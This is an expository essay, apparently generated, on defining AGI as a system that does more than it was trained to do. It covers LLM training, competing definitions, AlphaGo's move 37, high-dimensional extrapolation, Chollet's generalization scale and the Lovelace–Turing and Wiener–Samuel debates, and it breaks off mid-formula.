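# Defining artificial general intelligence by what a system does beyond its training

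## What AGI means and where the beyond-training definition comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability, at roughly the human level or above. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Beyond that, they disagree about what the term means. One common definition describes AGI as a system that exceeds its training, the process that adjusts a system so that it scores better on some objective.

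The beyond-training definition of AGI has two parts. The first is competence at tasks for which nobody trained the system. A chess program that could read the rules of draughts and then play a decent game would show a little of this. The second is acting on decisions that nobody trained the system to make. A trading program would do this if it met a market closure unlike anything in its training, chose to stop trading, and stopped. A system might meet only the first part if it answered unfamiliar questions very well but never acted unless a person told it to. This is a working definition with no known single author, and it combines several closely related definitions in the literature.

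### How developers train a model

The systems now in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs), which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. Given a stretch of text, it calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of one) that could come next.

The first stage is pre-training. Developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and run passages of it through the network. At each position they compare the probabilities with the token that in fact came next. If the network gave the true token probability p, the error at that position is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. Over N tokens the average error is

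L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Training aims to lower L, the training objective. An algorithm works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower L, then shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They often report L as perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

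Nobody needs to list tasks at this stage. The text contains recipes, proofs, court judgments and family quarrels, and anything that helps predict them lowers the error. Predicting the next word therefore takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser attributes this point to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

A network that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it in much the same way on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. This changes the training distribution, which is the range of cases the examples come from and how often each occurs, but the objective can stay the same.

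In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a problem many times without being given a worked answer. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human ratings, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An attempt can also be a long series of actions in which the network operates software, so this stage can train decisions as well as answers.

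Then the developers stop changing the parameters and release the model. A user's question changes the input to the calculation, not the parameters. The model can pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. What it picks up this way does not carry over to the next conversation unless the surrounding software keeps notes. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists continuous learning among the problems that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants solved before AGI. It contrasts people, who apply new experience to later situations, with models, which do not automatically update what they know.

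All useful models generalize to some extent, meaning they perform well on cases outside their training examples. The exact paragraph a user types has seldom appeared anywhere before, so the beyond-training definition must require more than unseen input. It requires a new task or a new decision, and much of the dispute is about how new it must be.

### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI fall roughly into three families, and the most common compares a system with the breadth of human ability. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the usual definition of AGI as a so far hypothetical AI system that does at least as well as people at "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) requires the full range of human problem solving, by any method. Meredith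 Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded version in 2023, with levels running from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and Dan Hendrycks and others have since turned breadth into a score. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Morris and her colleagues deliberately rated what a system can do rather than how it does it. Their scheme mentions learning new skills, but as one ability among many.

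The second yardstick is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some related definitions measure results instead of ability, such as the thresholds METR mentions of $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the charter's wording in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If she is right, a system could become an AGI, or stop being one, because a labour market changed, even if the system itself did not.

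The third family is about learning and novelty. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) states that an AGI "must generalize to situations unlike those in its training data", which is very close to the first clause of the beyond-training definition. The paper treats this as a necessary condition rather than a full definition, listing it among several problems that any plausible AGI must have solved. Another is learning from about as much experience as a person needs. The researcher François Chollet's account also belongs to this family because he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

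Of the three families of definitions, only the novelty family refers to training. Suppose a company listed every office job it could think of, collected millions of worked examples of each, and trained one model on all of them. If the model then outperformed people at most of those jobs with little supervision, it would meet the charter's wording, and with a long enough list it would meet the human-breadth wording too. Its success on those jobs would not show whether it met the beyond-training definition, which would depend on how it did at jobs the company had left off the list. Conversely, a system that could learn any simple board game from a few minutes of play, but could do nothing more, would regularly go beyond its training without meeting the definitions in either of the other families.

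In practice people mix the families of definitions. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives Hassabis's definition as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is about breadth. But his proposed test controls the training data. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, to keep general relativity out of the training text, and see whether it could derive the theory as Einstein did in 1915.

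### The history of the term

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term AGI. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* quotes a 1958 speech in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Forty years later, many researchers were instead working on single tasks, most famously with Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI caught on among people who wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in the field at the time, remembers the term less kindly, as "a pejorative" that sorted colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She points out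 that some of the narrow projects later helped to advance machine intelligence.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. His definition, which METR reproduces, describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that depended on human intelligence. It defines AGI by breadth and usefulness. The system must be able to acquire knowledge, but Gubrud set no requirement for how much that knowledge had to differ from what the system had already encountered.

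Gubrud's usage did not spread, and a second group came up with the same term around 2002. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) recalls choosing it as the title for an edited volume in discussion with several contributors, including Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The book came out in 2005, and a conference series followed in 2006. The group realised only later that Gubrud had used the term first.

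This second coinage emphasized learning. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the forthcoming book, described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". In Voss's account, an AGI would acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills autonomously and improve its own cognitive ability through "self-directed learning". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* takes a related idea from the early book on the subject, that of solving problems "in a non-domain-restricted way". Human intelligence remained a standard of comparison, however. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, described the field's goal as general intelligence comparable to that of humans and perhaps eventually greater. He thought it fairly straightforward to test for a finished AGI, for example a robot that could graduate from a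 university, but much harder to agree on a measure of partial progress.

In a 2023 paper, Goertzel lists several points on which he finds reasonably broad agreement in the field. The one that matters most for the beyond-training definition is that a generally intelligent system should handle "problems and situations quite different from those anticipated by its creators". Elsewhere in the paper, he writes of generalizing to contexts "qualitatively very different" from those the system has seen before.

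One phrasing measures novelty against what the system's makers expected, and the other against what the system has experienced. The difference hardly matters for a hand-written program, which contains little that its programmers did not think of. It matters a great deal for an LLM, because the developers never anticipated most of what users ask, yet the training text may hold thousands of examples of it. Goertzel applies this point to the models of mid-2023, which he calls "closed-scope" systems, able to do the kinds of task that people had already exemplified on the internet. He argues that users mistake this scope for generality because it is so broad compared with any one person's knowledge. Such a model could regularly surprise its makers and still not be general in his sense. He was judging GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so his verdict cannot be assumed to apply to the systems of 2026.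 He adds that no real system, human beings included, has unlimited generality, so going beyond training has to be a matter of degree.

Current reference pages express the idea more loosely. According to *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), AGI systems "conceivably could handle novel situations", whereas a narrow system performs well on a single task. The entry does not specify to whom or what the situations must be novel. Tom's Guide is closer to the working definition, describing AGI as "adapting to unfamiliar problems rather than relying on capabilities learned during training".

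The second clause, about decisions, has less precedent. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person choosing or approving each step. Voss required it in learning, and OpenAI's charter includes it for work, but neither wording depends on whether training covered the decision in question. The second clause adds the requirement that the decisions go beyond the system's training.

### The claims of 2026

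These distinctions became somewhat urgent on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer served as a contractual trigger, as it had in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in *The New Stack* quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

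The AGI Society, which publishes the research field's journal, responded within the week with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed and found that several had never been run on Astra. It also cautioned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalize and verify it.

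Much of the dispute that followed was between people using definitions from different families. Brockman stressed Astra's skill at operating a computer, such as filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, which is close to the charter's idea of valuable work. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales focused on breadth. He responded in Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, raised an objection about learning, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas had declared with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI was already here, because LLMs did things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They could all agree on every test result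 and still disagree about AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

No agreement had emerged by the start of December. Google DeepMind's leaders still placed AGI in the future. Hassabis, who had led the company until August, said in October that he expected it within two to three years. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, still described it as the company's guiding ambition on 30 November. Elsewhere, discussion had shifted to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). In the conference remarks of 1 December reported in Business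 Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman promised models that would be the smartest thing known in the universe and did not use the term AGI.

In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and it suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for setting them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. This fits poorly with the beyond-training definition, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pre-training improves. Developers normally compute it on text held back from training, so a low score shows generalization, but mainly to more text of the same sort.

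The exchange most directly about training followed an announcement on 20 November by Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and its library Mathlib have verified the proof. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

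Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours, while AI developers have billions of hours of driving data and still no car that can drive itself in all conditions. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do "with no prior training". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) collected several answers, including one from a user who accepted the twenty hours but argued that the seventeen-year-old had technically already had seventeen years of training.

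## Five things "trained for" can mean

LeCun and the user who answered him disagreed about what counts as training for a seventeen-year-old learning to drive. "Not trained for" is just as ambiguous when people apply it to machines. It has at least five meanings, and an output can fit one of them but none of the others.

- An *unseen case* is an input that was not among the training examples. If D is the set of examples and x is the new input, x is not in D.
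- A *new kind of task* is one to which no training example belongs. To apply this, someone must first fix a rule for sorting examples into kinds.
- *Unrewarded behaviour* is behaviour that would score badly if someone applied the training objective to it.
- *Unexpected behaviour* is behaviour that the developers did not foresee when they built the system.
- *Later learning* is gaining an ability after training has ended that the system did not have when it ended.

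Nobody trains a pocket calculator, but it can go through the same tests if the designers' work takes the place of training.

### A calculator, a spam filter and a translator

A calculator can correctly add 48,271 and 90,366, a sum that may never have been entered before. This does not take it beyond what it was built to do, because its circuits carry out a procedure that works for any two numbers that fit on the display. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, denies that such systems generalize at all. He argues that generalization requires uncertainty, so the new case must contain something that neither the system nor its maker could have known in advance. An algorithm that provably sorts every list never meets such a case. Chollet also quotes an older description of AI, paraphrased from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which machines do "tasks they have never seen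 and have not been prepared for beforehand". The calculator does not fit this description even when a sum is new, because its designers prepared it for all such sums.

A spam filter is a little different, because it can be wrong. Its developers train it on many messages that people have labelled as wanted or unwanted, and it generalizes when it correctly classifies messages with new wording. But sorting mail is all it does, its training objective rewards exactly that, and its developers built it to sort future mail. Some filters also keep learning after release as users report bad messages, but this only continues the training they already had.

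In the third, harder case, developers train a model only to predict the next token of text from the internet. A user types an English sentence followed by "In French:", and the model continues with a correct French translation. No one set translation as a task, but the internet contains phrase books, bilingual pages and language lessons. If tasks are whatever the text contains examples of, translation was part of the training. If the only task was the one the developers set, predicting tokens, then translating is an instance of it. Translation is a new kind of task only if a task must have its own labelled examples or its own score to count as part of training.

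The training objective rewarded translation, because translating well helps to predict bilingual pages. The first developers to see a model translate might well be surprised, but the next team would expect it, even with no change in what the network does.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game became one of the most studied moves in Go's recent history. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, as saying that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and the match 4–1.

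Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they trained the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. They first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions held back from training, it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. After this training, it beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Last, they trained a "value network" to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions from self-play games.

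During a real game, AlphaGo simulates possible continuations. At each step of a simulation it follows the move a that has the largest total of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a))

N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions they led to. P(a) is the probability that the network trained on human games gives the move. u(a) is a bonus that makes the program explore moves a person might play, and it shrinks as the program tries them. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has simulated most often.

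Move 37 had a P of 1 in 10,000, so its bonus before any simulations was proportional to 0.0001. A conventional alternative with a P of 0.2 would have a bonus that low only after 1,999 simulations, when it would be proportional to 0.2 / 2,000. The human examples therefore counted heavily against move 37, and only a high Q could keep the search coming back to it. Bailey draws the same conclusion in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*. Q measured the prospect of winning, because it came from the value network and from quick simulated games played to the end.

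With move 37, AlphaGo went beyond the human games but not beyond its objective. A human player would almost certainly have chosen a different move, but the later stages of training were meant to make AlphaGo better at winning. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a model's estimate for one position, so it does not rule out similar moves elsewhere in the 30 million positions.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program was merely a machine until he saw the move, which changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Creativity in one game is still a long way from generality. When Google announced the result, it described the ability to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks as the hallmark of true AGI, and as still far off.

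The table gives the verdicts for all four cases.

| Case | Unseen case? | New kind of task? | Unrewarded behaviour? | Unexpected behaviour? | Later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator on a new sum | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Spam filter on a new message | Yes | No | No | No | No, unless it keeps updating |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Yes | No | No for winning, yes for imitating people | Yes | No |
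| Next-word predictor that translates a new sentence | Yes | Depends on the rule for sorting tasks | No | Yes for the first team to see it | No |

Unrewarded behaviour is a strange thing to require of an AGI. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee and so received a reward of −1. Its play in that game was unrewarded behaviour, but nobody would call it a sign of general intelligence. A definition that used this reading would also need to require that the behaviour be good by some other standard, and specify whose. A better example would be a Go program that deliberately let a discouraged child win. The later discussion of decisions covers systems that pursue what their training rewarded instead of what their developers intended.

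Unexpected behaviour has a different weakness as a test, because it depends on what the developers know. A team that never looked at its training data would be surprised more often than a careful one, and its model would look more general for that reason alone. Surprise is more relevant to the objection, associated with Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

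### Inside and outside the data

Of the five readings, an unseen case is the easiest to check, and checking it can expose memorization. Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on positions from complete human games. It memorized how those games had ended, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. When they used positions that each came from a different game of self-play, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234, so the network did almost as well on new positions as on old ones. However, every useful model can handle unseen cases, and so can the calculator.

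One could try to strengthen the reading with geometry. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so it is also a point in a space with that many dimensions. Perhaps a case goes beyond the training only if it lies outside the region that the training points span. The usual way to define that region is the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the points:

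Hull(X) = { w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N : every w ≥ 0 and the w's add up to 1 }

For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when the new point is inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when the point is outside. This matches the everyday idea that filling in between known cases is easier than going past them.

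*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that the idea fails for the kind of data that AI systems use. On a line, a new random point is equally likely to take any place in the ordering, so it falls outside the range of N earlier points with probability 2/(N + 1). With 999 earlier points, that is 1 in 500. With many dimensions, there are many more directions in which a point can fall outside the range. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that most of the space is also near the edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the radius contains 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 99.4%.

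The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues use, which they credit to the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi, concerns N points drawn evenly at random from a ball with d dimensions. In the form they print, as d grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull tends to

0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d, and 1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d

At 100 dimensions, the threshold is 2⁵⁰ / 100, or about 11 trillion examples. The experiments used about a million training images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and each image had 150,528 dimensions.

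The second half of the printed theorem sets the number of points too low. A threshold near 2^(d/2) is for when any of the N points first falls inside the hull of the others. Far more points are needed before the hull covers most of the ball. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) cites a proof that this takes roughly d^(d/2) points, and *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) also finds that the number grows faster than exponentially. At 100 dimensions, d^(d/2) is 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰. The corrected figure strengthens the argument based on the theorem. For a cube, however, the number of points grows only exponentially.

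Real images do not fill a ball evenly, but Balestriero and colleagues found that data lying on a simpler surface does not necessarily make interpolation common. They tested artificial data that lay along a winding curve, where a single number locates each point. The number of examples required for interpolation still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. They then measured what share of test images fell inside the hull of the training images in three collections of real images. They started with part of each image and added pixels, and the share fell towards zero long before they reached whole images.

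They also tried the 512 features that a trained network, ResNet18, computes from each image. Similar images should have similar features. With 10 features chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull. That fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

So an ordinary image classifier extrapolates on almost every image it is given, and often classifies it correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalize, and they call for better geometrical definitions. For the beyond-training definition, this makes "outside the span of the data" nearly as weak a criterion as "not in the data", since a program that can only tell cats from dogs would meet it. LeCun can hold, without contradiction, that deployed models extrapolate all the time and that they learn much less like people than their admirers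 suppose.

A measure of how far outside the hull a case lies might do better. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images fall outside the hull even in a space of 64 learned features, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". How hard a new case is depends on the regularities in the problem as well as on its distance from the data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain classes of function with very many variables, an approximation can stay reliable some way outside the sampled region. With one variable, the error shrinks exponentially inside the region but only as a power of the amount of information outside it. With infinitely many variables, the error already shrinks as a power inside the region, and going outside may only make that power smaller. Neither distance nor regularity shows whether the task is of a new kind.

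### Chollet's grades of generalization

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalization by who has met the situation before. *System-centric generalization* is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, and the usual test on held-back examples measures it. *Developer-aware generalization* is the ability to handle situations neither the system nor its developer has encountered. He notes that the two become the same if one treats the developer as part of the system.

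The distinction matters because developers can put their own knowledge into a program. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developer has really solved the problem, by working out its abstract form and writing the solution as code. Even if the program had never processed a particular puzzle, its author understood puzzles of that kind very well. The same objection applies to a large set of tests if the developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for each.

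Developer-aware generalization is a stricter condition than unexpected behaviour. A translation that surprises a model's developers fails Chollet's condition if the training text contained it. Move 37 comes closer to meeting it, because the position in the game was probably new to everyone. But the task itself was familiar, and Chollet uses a separate scale to distinguish new situations within a known task from new tasks.

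The scale runs from no generalization to extreme generalization. Systems at the bottom, such as the sorting algorithm or a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility, face no uncertainty. *Local generalization* means handling new cases from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after seeing plenty of examples. Chollet's example is a classifier that recognizes cats and dogs in new photographs. The spam filter is another, and AlphaGo probably is too, despite its skill, because it only faced legal Go positions.

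*Broad generalization* means handling a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would have it. *Extreme generalization* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered, across a wide range of domains. Chollet uses "generality" for extreme generalization over the range of human experience. In 2019, before the models now in dispute existed, he thought that arguably no AI system had reached even broad generalization, and that living things were the only examples of extreme generalization.

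On his account, people pass in both senses. They adapt to new situations after little experience, and people today handle situations that no one faced while the species was evolving. Evolution takes the place of the developer here. This partly answers the NDTV commenter who counted seventeen years of life as driver training, because those years were real preparation, but neither they nor evolution included driving a car.

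The scale combines how unfamiliar a case is with how wide a range of cases the system can handle, though the two can vary separately. A program might handle very strange positions in one game, or slightly unusual requests in a thousand professions. The scale's boundaries are also informal. Deciding whether a task shares "only abstract commonalities" with a language model's training data would require knowing what is in trillions of tokens of text. Chollet's formal measure, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, is partly an attempt to be more exact.

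### Holding back a kind of task, and learning it later

One practical way to make "new kind of task" exact is to choose something and keep it out of the training data. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) borrows two methods for this from data science. One is out-of-time testing, in which developers train a system only on material from before a certain date and test it on something that came later. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined the work of earlier researchers and needed no laboratory. The test is whether a system trained only on earlier material could produce something equivalent. Hassabis's proposed test with general relativity works the same way.

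Group testing holds back a category of training data instead of a time period. Developers might remove everything about a subject in one language, keep the material about it in other languages, and ask the system to write a textbook on the subject in the first language. In a harder version, the system would have to identify the missing subjects itself and fill the gaps.

If nothing leaked into the training data, both methods show that the system could not have copied a particular answer. They do not by themselves make the kind of task new. Training data that ends before Bitcoin would still include many research papers. The textbook test leaves material on both the subject and the language in the training data, so it tests whether the system can combine them. Most human work depends on this ability, but it is a smaller step than Chollet's extreme generalization. A claim about a new kind of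 task should state what the developers removed from the training data and what related material they left in.

Later learning avoids the question of what was in the training data by looking at what a system becomes able to do after training. If it could not do something when training stopped but can after a few hours of practice, it acquired the ability afterwards. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to sort existing definitions of AGI into those that require a system to do tasks "out of the box" and those that require it to be able to learn them. They prefer definitions based on learning, partly because these come with an obvious measure, the speed at which a system adapts to a new task. A definition based on what a system can already do requires an ever-growing list of tests.

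Speed of learning is the right measure, but it means little without a record of what the system could do at the start. Learning Portuguese in an hour is much less remarkable for a model that could already use Spanish. Systems that never stop training, such as a spam filter that adjusts to each report, also have no period after training in which to test them. A fixed starting date solves this well enough for a test, as long as the testers check what the system can do on that date.

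AlphaGo shows why the difference between having a skill and acquiring one matters. Chollet points out that no one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have learned many other things the same way. Playing well is therefore good evidence of a person's intelligence, but not of a machine's if its developers designed or trained it to play that one game. The same is true of Go. Lee Sedol could have spent a week learning a new card game, which AlphaGo had no way to do.

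## Whether a machine can do more than it was made to do

Long before anyone trained a machine, people asked whether one could go beyond what its makers put into it. One old objection is that a machine can only do what people have put into it. If so, no tests are needed, because nothing AlphaGo or a language model did could count as going further, however skilful it was.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

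Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), discussed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. According to *Ada Lovelace* (2012), people were still unsure how much the invention mattered. In Note G, Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate any new mathematical truth.

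Later critics of AI turned the remark into an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A machine does only what its instructions order.
2. People can order only what they already know how to do.
3. To originate something is to do what nobody yet knew how to do.
4. Therefore a machine originates nothing.

Lovelace's own sentence is milder. It states what the engine can do and, as Alan Turing pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), does not include the word "only". In the same note, Lovelace set out the steps by which the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. Anyone who ran those steps for long enough would reach values that nobody had calculated before. So the claim that people can order only "what they already know how to do" must mean that they know the procedure, not necessarily the results.

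Even on that reading, the claim fails if someone can order a machine to search for a procedure. For example, a programmer may know how to make a machine adjust its play after each defeat without knowing how to play well.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines Lovelace knew about gave her no reason to expect originality, but said this did not rule out originality in machines. He also answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new, saying that people cannot be certain their own original work didn't simply grow from what others had taught them.

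Turing thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. This reply is weak on its own, since a badly wired lamp can surprise an electrician. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He answered that the same would be true if a person or a book had surprised him.

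He then explained why people find the objection persuasive. They assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences, so working them out adds nothing. The rules of chess show that this is false. They determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has ever known the answer, including the people who wrote the rules.

Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

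### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, two people debated a machine of this sort in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His main evidence was a draughts program developed at IBM.

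A simple game-playing program of the time gave each position a score, which can be written as

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_n f_n

Each f is a number describing the position, such as the value of the pieces a side has lost or how freely its pieces can move. Each w is a weight that determines how much the corresponding f counts. In the most rigid programs, the programmer set the weights permanently. A learning program stopped from time to time, went through the record of past games, looked for the weights that best matched the games it had won, and then resumed play with those weights.

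Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the draughts program was markedly better than the man who had programmed it. It could use only the features it had been given, but Wiener saw originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted those features. It was still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because it used the same strategy at every stage of the game.

Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build. But he also argued that a machine works so much faster than people do that they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when it is too late to step in.

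Arthur Samuel, who had programmed the draughts player, disagreed. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces part of his reply from September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, he argued, and apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

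Samuel and Wiener could agree about everything that happened on the draughts board. Samuel had written the rule for finding weights, so he could treat whatever weights it found as his own doing. Wiener cared about what Samuel could have supplied by himself, and Samuel could not have written out a set of weights that he knew would beat him. Another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, shows the difference more clearly. The factory makes so many bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. On Samuel's account, nothing came out that the owner had not put in, even though the owner neither wanted nor foresaw the result.

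Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a set of draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also observed that computers had handled information far better than Wiener had expected in the early 1950s.

One can accept Samuel's premise and still reject the limit people often draw from it. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) grants that if a computer ever thinks, learns and creates, it will do so because of its program, but denies that the computer can therefore be no more intelligent than its programmer. The program would have to examine its own performance, diagnose its failures and change itself to do better.

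### Whether anything can exceed training

Today's version of the objection replaces the programmer's instructions with training. Let A be the network's design and the training algorithm, D the training data, and r the random numbers used along the way. Together these determine the parameters, θ:

θ = T(A, D, r)

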